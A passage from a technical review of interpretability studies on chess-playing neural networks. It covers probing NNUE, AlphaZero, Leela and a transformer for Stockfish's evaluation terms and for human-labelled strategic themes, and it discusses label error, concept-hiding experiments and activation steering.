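Pálsson and Björnsson also trained linear probes on NNUE's input and on the activations after its first hidden layer. They used ridge regression, which shrinks a probe's weights but, unlike the penalty in the AlphaZero study, doesn't set most of them to zero. In the hidden layer, material had the highest r², and threats and king safety had the lowest. Threats also scored low in AlphaZero, possibly because of that study's penalty. Because threats scored low in NNUE without that penalty, it is more likely that Stockfish's formula for threats is part of the problem.

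Every term scored higher in the hidden layer than in the input. The r² for winnable was more than four times as high, while the score for space hardly rose. The researchers take the increases as evidence that the network learns to represent these concepts. But the layer only computes weighted sums of the input and clips them, and a linear probe could in principle compute the same sums. As in AlphaZero, some of the increase may come only from gathering information into fewer numbers, since NNUE's input is a very sparse list that relates the pieces to the king's position.

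The researchers then fitted separate probes for eight ranges of the number of pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns. Winnable and passed pawns became easier to predict as pieces came off. King safety and threats were relatively easier to predict with many pieces, and again with only five to eight. The late rise for king safety probably comes mostly from the king's distance to its nearest pawn, not from attacks. That distance also affects the term's endgame value, and it is useful to know in a simple ending.

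### Positions where the two evaluations disagree

Pálsson and Björnsson next looked for positions where the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. When they inspected these positions, NNUE usually seemed to evaluate threats better, including some that would take several moves to carry out. They show four examples.

In one position, White has a rook and knight against two rooks and is a pawn behind. White's knight can jump from e4 to f6, where it attacks Black's king on g8 and rook on d7 at once. NNUE's score favours White. The hand-written Threats row cannot include the attack on the rook, because the knight doesn't attack it yet. The king-safety formula does count f6 as a safe check, but with Stockfish 12's constants, the check adds 792 points to the danger while the absence of a white queen subtracts 873.

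Another example is a pawn ending with Black to move. White has pawns on g2 and h6, and Black has one on b3. The pawns on h6 and b3 are both two moves from promotion, so their basic rank bonuses are equal. But Black promotes first, and the new queen on b1 checks White's king on g6, so White has to answer the check instead of promoting. NNUE's score favours Black, but the hand-written score doesn't.

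The other two examples concern king safety:

| Attacker | Defender's king | Material | Hand-written score favours | NNUE score favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with queen on a3 and rook on a8 | c1 | Equal pieces, Black two pawns behind | Black | White, slightly |
| White, with queen on b2, bishop on b5 and other pieces | c8 | Equal pieces, White three pawns behind | White | Black, slightly |

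In both, king safety contributes most to the hand-written score, and the researchers consider NNUE's score correct. They found that the hand-written evaluation often exaggerates the danger when a rook or queen can attack the king immediately.

The formula shows how this can happen. In the first of these positions, Black's rook can give check on c8 and the queen can give check on c5, and White cannot capture either piece. In Stockfish 12, these checks add at least 1,084 + 772 = 1,856 points to the danger. Those points alone would produce a penalty of (841, 116). The game phase is 0.33, so the blended penalty would be about 350 units, or more than a pawn and a half. The two available checks cancel most of White's two-pawn lead, although the formula doesn't take into account whether either check achieves anything.

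### What the shared search shows

McGrath and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's network takes queen captures into account because AlphaZero has no quiescence search. This can't explain the differences between NNUE and the hand-written evaluation, because Stockfish searches captures whichever one it uses, so neither has to account for recaptures. The differences must come from the evaluations themselves, and the king-safety examples suggest that errors in the hand-written terms cause some of them.

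McGrath and colleagues partly attributed AlphaZero's recognition of threats to its learning to predict moves as well as results. NNUE outputs only an evaluation. As Pálsson and Björnsson point out, its scores still reflect forks and promotions, so a network can learn such patterns without learning to predict moves.

The r² for king safety could be low partly because Stockfish squares the danger count, while both the regression and the probes were linear. A regression on the separate ingredients would show how much the squaring contributes.

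Pálsson proposes adjusting the constants of the king-safety formula so that a probe can predict the term as well as possible from NNUE's activations. He adds that the formula would have to stay within what counts as king safety. Without that limit, the adjusted term would start to approximate NNUE's behaviour as a whole. Even with it, the result would describe NNUE's king safety, which may have its own errors.

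### NNUE's training targets

NNUE's scores depend on what its developers trained it to predict. According to Stockfish's announcement of NNUE, the network learned from evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Stockfish had used only the hand-written evaluation until then, so the training targets probably came from it.

The 2023 paper doesn't state the training targets for the official network in version 14.1. Pálsson writes that Stockfish's network was trained by supervised learning on existing data, and that the targets for such networks can be game results or a strong engine's scores after a deep search.

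If some of the targets did come from searches with the hand-written evaluation, NNUE learned part of that evaluation. A search of a few moves finds the fork on f6, so its score already includes the win of a rook. A network can learn to recognise such forks from these scores, even if the evaluation at the end of each line is crude. But in a slow attack on the king, a moderate search may end before the outcome is clear, and the target then contains the hand-written king-safety score. Such targets would push NNUE towards the old formula, which would make the remaining disagreement more striking. If the targets came from Leela, the disagreement could also include Leela's errors.

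The four positions don't show how often NNUE is right, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. They don't report how many positions passed their filter or how many of those NNUE judged correctly. A deep search by an independent engine could check every position in the filtered set. For endings with few pieces, such as the five-piece pawn ending above, an endgame database gives the exact result.

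### Hiding one concept at a time

Even with correct labels, a successful probe doesn't show that a network relies on a concept, as the bishop and knight pairs showed earlier. That result comes from a 2024 experiment in which Pálsson and Björnsson trained new networks without certain positions. They used Stockfish 15.1's design, the project's official training program and data generated by Leela. To train the bishop-pair network, for example, the program discarded every position in which only one side had both bishops and kept sampling until each batch was full. They also trained a regular network on all the data.

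This method requires exactly defined concepts because the program has to determine whether the concept is present in each position. This is hard for mobility, which is present to some degree in almost every position. The concept also has to be rare enough that removing the positions that contain it leaves enough data. The largest reduction was under 14%. The concept must be able to disappear during a game, because otherwise all later positions would be removed from every game in which it occurred.

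The researchers chose some concepts that chess books consider important and some that they don't. They invented one, exactly five pawns on dark squares, because they expected it to be irrelevant. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three fixed search depths:

| Hidden positions | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
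| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on squares of opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

As the researchers expected, the loss for the invented concept isn't statistically significant. This result also works as a control, since it shows that removing positions doesn't always weaken the network noticeably.

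The restricted networks also valued the pieces differently. The one trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight. Leaving out rook-pair positions made little difference to the value of the second rook.

When trained without positions in which only one side had a queen, the network valued the queen about half a pawn less than before. It could still learn much of the queen's value from other positions, such as those with two queens against one. The loss of 31.6 Elo therefore measures the effect of excluding one kind of position from training. A network that had learned nothing about the queen's value would surely lose far more. The researchers also acknowledge that hiding a concept may remove useful knowledge about other concepts that tend to occur with it.

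### Probe accuracy and playing strength

Pálsson and Björnsson then tested whether probes could reveal which concepts mattered. They sampled one million positions from ordinary games on Lichess and probed the networks after their second layer. Their probes were a linear model, a set of decision trees, and a neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units.

For each type of probe they tried three measures. One was plain accuracy on the regular network. Another was the fall in accuracy from the regular network to the one trained without the concept. The third was the gain in accuracy over an untrained network. The table gives each measure's correlation with the loss in Elo. In brackets is the average error, in Elo, when a linear formula based on that measure predicts the loss for a concept left out of the fitting:

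| Probe | Accuracy | Fall after hiding the concept | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (9.6) | 0.83 (5.7) | 0.64 (10.5) |
| Decision trees | 0.68 (9.8) | 0.87 (5.8) | 0.67 (10.2) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.8) | 0.92 (3.7) | 0.72 (8.9) |

Plain accuracy predicted Elo loss only moderately well. The queen concept had the highest accuracy and the largest loss, and the pawn concept had the lowest accuracy and the smallest loss. But the correlation was 0.69, so the linear probe's accuracy explains slightly less than half of the variance in Elo losses. Predicting each concept's loss as the average of the other five gives an error of 10.2 Elo, and using the linear probe's accuracy reduces this only to 9.6.

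The correlations are also very uncertain because they are based on only six concepts. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from −0.20 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.73, and from 0.43 to 0.99 for one of 0.92. The neural-network probe's advantage over the linear one could easily be due to chance, and the researchers say more concepts are needed.

Probes for the queen and bishop-pair concepts became noticeably less accurate when networks were trained without any positions containing the concept being probed. For the less important concepts, accuracy stayed about the same. A probe can therefore detect a knight-pair advantage in a network that had no opportunity to learn its value. The activations still contain information about where the knights stand, and the concept can be computed from that.

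Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy as a baseline slightly lowered the correlations in this experiment. This suggests that a large improvement over an untrained network isn't a reliable sign of importance. The result doesn't undermine the more modest finding of McGrath and colleagues, who used an untrained network to show that training had changed how AlphaZero represents concepts.

### What exact labels leave open

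The labels in this experiment contain no error, because no tuned constant affects whether only one side has a pair of bishops. Even so, probe accuracy couldn't separate the bishop pair from the less important knight pair. Replacing Stockfish's king-safety term with a perfect measure would therefore strengthen a claim that the network contains information about king safety, but it wouldn't show how much the network relies on that information.

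Exact labels can also be hard for a linear probe. Suppose a layer encodes the number of pawns on dark squares. A threshold that accepts five pawns also accepts six, so a linear probe on that number cannot single out positions with exactly five. The "only one side" concepts are similarly hard because they are false both when neither side has the pieces and when both sides do. Part of the low accuracy for the pawn concept may therefore come from its definition rather than its irrelevance to chess.

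Hiding a concept is practical for NNUE because training one network takes about 12 hours on a single graphics card, according to Pálsson. Few researchers could retrain AlphaZero, and Stockfish's numerical terms don't divide positions neatly into those with and without a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson describe amnesic probing, an alternative from language research. It removes from a trained network's activations whatever a linear probe uses to predict the label, then measures how the network's output changes. Later layers can sometimes recover the information, because the method removes only its linear part.

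Using Stockfish's terms as labels would reintroduce label error into this method. The king-safety formula includes mobility, so removing everything that predicts the king-safety label could also remove some information about mobility. If the network then evaluated positions differently, a researcher could not tell whether it had relied on king safety or mobility.

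## Checks from move choices and from human-annotated positions

Two recent studies each avoid part of the problem with probing for Stockfish's terms. Sandmann and colleagues read move probabilities from every layer of a Leela Chess Zero network and measured how the preferred moves changed Stockfish 8's scores for those terms, without training a probe to predict them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes on labels from human experts instead of the engine's terms.

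### Reading a move from every layer

The Leela network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and each layer holds 768 activations for every square of the board. After the last layer, the policy head turns the activations into a probability for each legal move. Sandmann and colleagues switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the policy head. This technique, called the logit lens, estimates what the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

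The early layers play badly. In a tournament between the layers, layer 5 reached 993 Elo, layer 11 reached 1,117 and the full network reached 2,268.

Let π_ℓ(m) be the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, and s′ the position after that move. The average change in a term c is then

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) [c(s′) − c(s)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves. In this invented example, c is the safety of the player's own king:

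| Move | Change in own king safety | Probability at an early layer | Probability at a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet king move | +20 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Pawn advance in front of the king | −30 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Average change** | | **−5** | **+8** |

The researchers calculated this average for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. They ran Stockfish 8 on each position and on the result of every legal move, usually 30 to 40 of them, and recorded all 93 values from the point of view of the player who moved. Their main results use blended values. The blended total omits the scale factor and the bonus for the side to move. They separately plot Stockfish's final evaluation, which includes both.

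They classed four terms as safety-related: each side's king safety and each side's threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that increased the player's own threats and exposed the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preferred moves increasingly protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The heights of the four curves can't be compared, because many terms are zero in a large share of positions, which pulls their averages towards zero by different amounts.

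### Which label errors cancel

As before, write a label as c = k + e, the concept plus the label error. The change caused by a move is

c(s′) − c(s) = [k(s′) − k(s)] + [e(s′) − e(s)]

so an error that is the same before and after the move disappears. If Stockfish overrates a king's pawn shelter by 50 units, a rook move on the other wing leaves the mistake in place and the difference is correct.

A comparison between two layers removes even more. Each layer's probabilities add up to 1, so the starting label c(s) lowers every layer's average by the same amount, and

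Δc_late − Δc_early = Σ [π_late(m) − π_early(m)] c(s′)

The label of the starting position therefore has no effect on the trend across layers, and neither does an error that is the same after every legal move. Only errors that differ between one layer's preferred moves and another's can affect the trend.

Captures cause errors of this kind because they change the game phase, and with it the blended value of terms that the capture doesn't otherwise affect. With Stockfish 12's constants, taking a rook lowers the phase by about 0.11 unless the phase is already at one of its limits. If a sheltered king scores 160 in the middlegame and 0 in the endgame, its blended score then falls by 18 units. The score of a king under attack can rise after the same capture, because its middlegame penalty counts for less.

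Captures also leave positions that are not quiet. Suppose White's bishop takes a knight on f6, Black's queen stands on d8 with nothing in between, and Black will recapture with the g-pawn. Before the recapture, Black gets 173 units in Stockfish 12's middlegame table for the pawn's threat to the bishop. White gets 79 units for the bishop's attack on the queen, up from 55 for its earlier attack on the knight. Both sides' threat scores have risen, but the players are halfway through an even exchange, and both threats will disappear when Black recaptures.

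After a move, it is always the opponent's turn. Stockfish's threat bonuses suit the player's own threats, which the opponent can still answer, but are far too small for the opponent's threats, as in the earlier example of the undefended queen. The label therefore understates the danger of the worst moves, which are probably more common in the weak early layers. Checks are also a problem because the researchers evaluated the position after every legal move, including moves that give check, while Stockfish's evaluation code assumes that no king is in check.

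### Could label error produce the trend?

Random-looking label errors are unlikely to explain why the study found that both threats terms fall with depth, since every layer uses the same labels for the same moves and the researchers averaged over 10,000 positions. Errors that depend on the type of move are a more serious possibility. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues describe in detail, the early layers preferred greedy captures, layer 9 a check and layer 12 a quiet rook move. If early layers capture more often in general, the half-finished exchanges would inflate both threats terms in those layers, and both would then fall with depth.

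Game phase could add to this. When both kings are sheltered, fewer captures would make both look safer, which is again the observed direction. When a king is under attack, the error would go the other way. Label error could therefore account for some of the trend, but nobody has measured how much.

The published curves also include the middlegame and endgame values, which don't depend on the phase. Comparing these with the blended curves would isolate the effect of blending. Dealing with unquiet positions would require recalculating the averages using only quiet moves, or applying the terms after a quiescence search.

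The late layers' change of preference comes from the network's own probabilities, so it would be real even if move types explained the entire trend. That explanation would only cast doubt on describing the change as a preference for safety. Sandmann and colleagues include avoiding sacrifices and preferring quiet moves in "safe play", so a preference for safety overlaps with a preference for certain move types.

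### Steering the network with Stockfish's terms

The researchers studied safe play because, in many chess puzzles, a middle layer found the winning move but the full network chose another. They call these forgotten puzzles. Of 8,648 such puzzles, 87.3% had a solution that involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. If a preference for safety in the later layers was responsible, weakening it should bring the solutions back.

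To do this, they looked for a direction in the activations that changes the full network's preference for a term. Stockfish's numbers stay fixed when the activations change, so the gradient of that preference is

∇Δc_L = Σ [c(s′) − c(s)] ∇π_L(m)

where π_L(m) is the full network's probability for the move. Each gradient on the right shows how to change the activations h to make one move more likely, and Stockfish's term decides how much that move counts. The researchers averaged the result over 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games and over all 64 squares, then scaled it to length 1. This gave a vector v̂ of 768 numbers for each term and layer. They added it to the activations of every square:

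h′ = h + α × (average length of h) × v̂

A positive α strengthens the preference for the term and a negative α weakens it. They tried strengths up to 1.5 in both directions.

The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, with α = −0.5. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The researchers also tested this setting on the forgotten puzzles. After they removed 53 that also appeared among the ordinary ones, the network solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

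Choosing the best of many settings and measuring its benefit on the same puzzles would exaggerate that benefit. The researchers therefore repeatedly chose the term, layer and strength on a random half of the ordinary puzzles and tested them on the other half. The solve rate on the second half averaged 92.3%. In all 200 repetitions, the chosen term was one of the four safety terms, and in 180 it was the opponent's threats at layer 13. Fifty random directions tested the same way did much worse.

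### What steering supports about the labels

These results are good evidence that Stockfish 8's threats terms contain information that matters for the network's choice of moves. A label unrelated to those choices would not keep producing the best direction on held-out puzzles. The researchers also changed the activations and observed the effect on the output, which avoids one weakness of the probing experiments.

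But steering has the same problem with systematic errors as a linear probe. The gradient for c is the gradient for k plus the gradient for e, so an error that favours certain moves becomes part of the direction. This is hard to notice when testing on puzzles. The first move of the solution was a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so a vector that only made forcing moves more likely would also recover many of them.

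Sandmann and colleagues tested this objection by measuring how well each of 31 terms distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the alternatives in the same position. Terms that did this better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the best solve rate. They also fitted a straight line to the 27 terms outside the safety group. Both threats terms and the opponent's king safety steered better than the line predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. Move types therefore explain part of the effect but probably not all.

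Steering with the label for the safety of the player's own king helped only slightly, and only in the last layers. It reached a solve rate of 90.9%, compared with 91.8% to 92.4% for the other three labels. The steering result therefore supports this label less strongly than the one for threats. The network may give less weight to its own king's safety in these puzzles, or Stockfish's formula may measure that safety poorly.

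A higher solve rate on puzzles doesn't mean the safety preference is bad in ordinary play. The final layer raised the tournament rating by about 600 Elo, so it is very useful overall. In the forgotten puzzles, however, it leads the network away from its training goal. On these puzzles, the researchers ran the search that had generated the network's training data, and an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

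### Human labels for standard chess and Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues studied a different transformer, with 18 layers and 270 million parameters. According to Sandmann and colleagues, its developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations. The network plays at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting positions.

The human labels for standard chess came from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts sorted by strategic theme. Lomasov and colleagues used six of the themes and added 240 Chess960 positions from high-level games, 40 for each theme. Annotators rated above 2200 labelled the Chess960 positions. Because memorised openings help little in Chess960, the researchers expected these positions to show whether the network recognises a concept in unfamiliar positions.

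They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The most successful, a concept vector, looks for a sparse vector v such that v · r is larger for a position with the concept than for one without it, where r stands for the activations. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Concept | Standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
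| Advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advance of the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

In the early layers, accuracy reached about 85% for the best concepts, but by layer 15 it had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%. A logistic regression and a small neural network showed a similar decline from lower starting points.

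The logistic regression averaged 76.5% on standard chess and the concept vectors averaged 82%, but the vectors may look better partly because of how the researchers scored them. Their training compares pairs of positions, and ordering a pair correctly is easier than classifying a single position. If the scores for positions with and without a concept follow two normal distributions with equal spread, a probe that classifies 76.5% of single positions correctly orders about 85% of pairs correctly, so pairwise scoring could explain the entire gap.

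Lomasov and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Chess960 to memorised patterns. They summarise the drop from standard chess as 10–20%, but in their results it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points across the three probes. Different people annotated the two sets of positions, so a probe could lose accuracy because the annotators understood a theme differently, even if the network recognised it equally well.

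### The decline with depth

The falling accuracy resembles the decline that McGrath and colleagues found for some of Stockfish's terms in AlphaZero. Human labels contain none of Stockfish's tuned constants or square bonuses, so label error is less likely to be the only cause of the decline in AlphaZero.

The similarity is only partial, because accuracy fell with depth for all six human concepts in the transformer, while some simple labels in AlphaZero, such as the difference in piece counts, became easier to predict. The networks also differ in design and training. AlphaZero is a convolutional network that learned from its own games, while the transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations and takes a move as well as a position as input.

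The probes' access to the move may explain much of the transformer's decline in accuracy across layers. The concept vector and the logistic regression read the activations that belong to the move, and the solutions in the test suite apply the theme. If the move is b2–b4, a probe can detect a queenside pawn advance from the move alone. Early layers probably keep the move's identity in an accessible form, while later layers turn it into an estimate of how good the move is. Accuracy would then fall even if the network had never represented the theme.

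The differences between the concepts fit this explanation. Accuracy on standard chess was highest for pawn play, pawn advances and knight outposts, which often point to a particular kind of move. It was lowest for control of the centre and open lines, which many kinds of move can serve. A probe given only the move would provide a baseline.

### Engine and human labels on the same network

An experiment on AlphaZero compares the two kinds of label more directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), fitted concept vectors to both Stockfish's terms and the themes of the Strategic Test Suite. They measured how often the vectors ordered unseen examples correctly:

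| Labels | Last layer before the outputs split | In the value output | In the policy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pieces are on the board | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish's terms | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Strategic Test Suite themes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The themes were still easy to detect at the end of AlphaZero's main network, but they had nearly disappeared by layer 15 of the transformer. So human concepts fade in the later layers of some strong chess networks, but not all. The experiment covers only late layers, so the themes may have been even easier to detect in earlier ones.

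The human labels also have an advantage of 0.16 over Stockfish's terms for AlphaZero in the first column, but chance could account for it. The gap is only about 1.7 times its combined standard error, based on standard errors of 0.09 for the themes and 0.03 for Stockfish's terms. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Experts chose the test positions as clear examples of a theme, while the test with Stockfish's terms also includes ranking positions where a concept is only weakly present.

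Schut and colleagues also tested whether the human-labelled vectors affected AlphaZero's play. When they moved the network's activations towards a theme's vector, it solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was larger for vectors that had ordered unseen positions more accurately. Labels from people and from Stockfish can both yield directions that influence a network's moves.

### Errors in human labels

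The main problem with the human labels is that there are so few of them. The Strategic Test Suite has 100 positions per theme, so a test set made from a fifth of them has only 20 per theme. The Chess960 set has 40 positions per theme. If a probe is right in 75% of 80 test positions, half of them with the concept, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Several of the differences between standard chess and Chess960 are no larger than that, but they are consistently in the same direction, so chance is less likely to explain all of them.

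Small sets also make it hard to fit a probe. Each concept has about 100 positive examples in standard chess, but the logistic regression can use 1,024 activations. The neural-network probe has more than 2,000 parameters, and its accuracy on standard chess was only 57% to 67%. It probably performed worst because it had too little data, so its low accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are absent.

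Experts can disagree about whether a knight's square is a true outpost or whether one side controls the centre. The Chess960 study doesn't report how often its annotators agreed, so the accuracy a perfect probe could reach is unknown.

Themed test suites introduce a systematic error. A position belongs to a theme because its best move illustrates that theme, but it may also contain other concepts. Lomasov and colleagues left out overlapping themes, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a fifth of the positions labelled as having no knight outpost did have one, a perfect outpost detector would score only 90% on a balanced test.

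Researchers could separate the effects of the labels from those of the networks by computing Stockfish's terms for the human-annotated positions and fitting probes for both kinds of label to the same activations. Knight outposts would be a good place to start because Stockfish's code has an explicit bonus for them. Positions where the code and the annotators disagree would show which label the network's activations match more closely.
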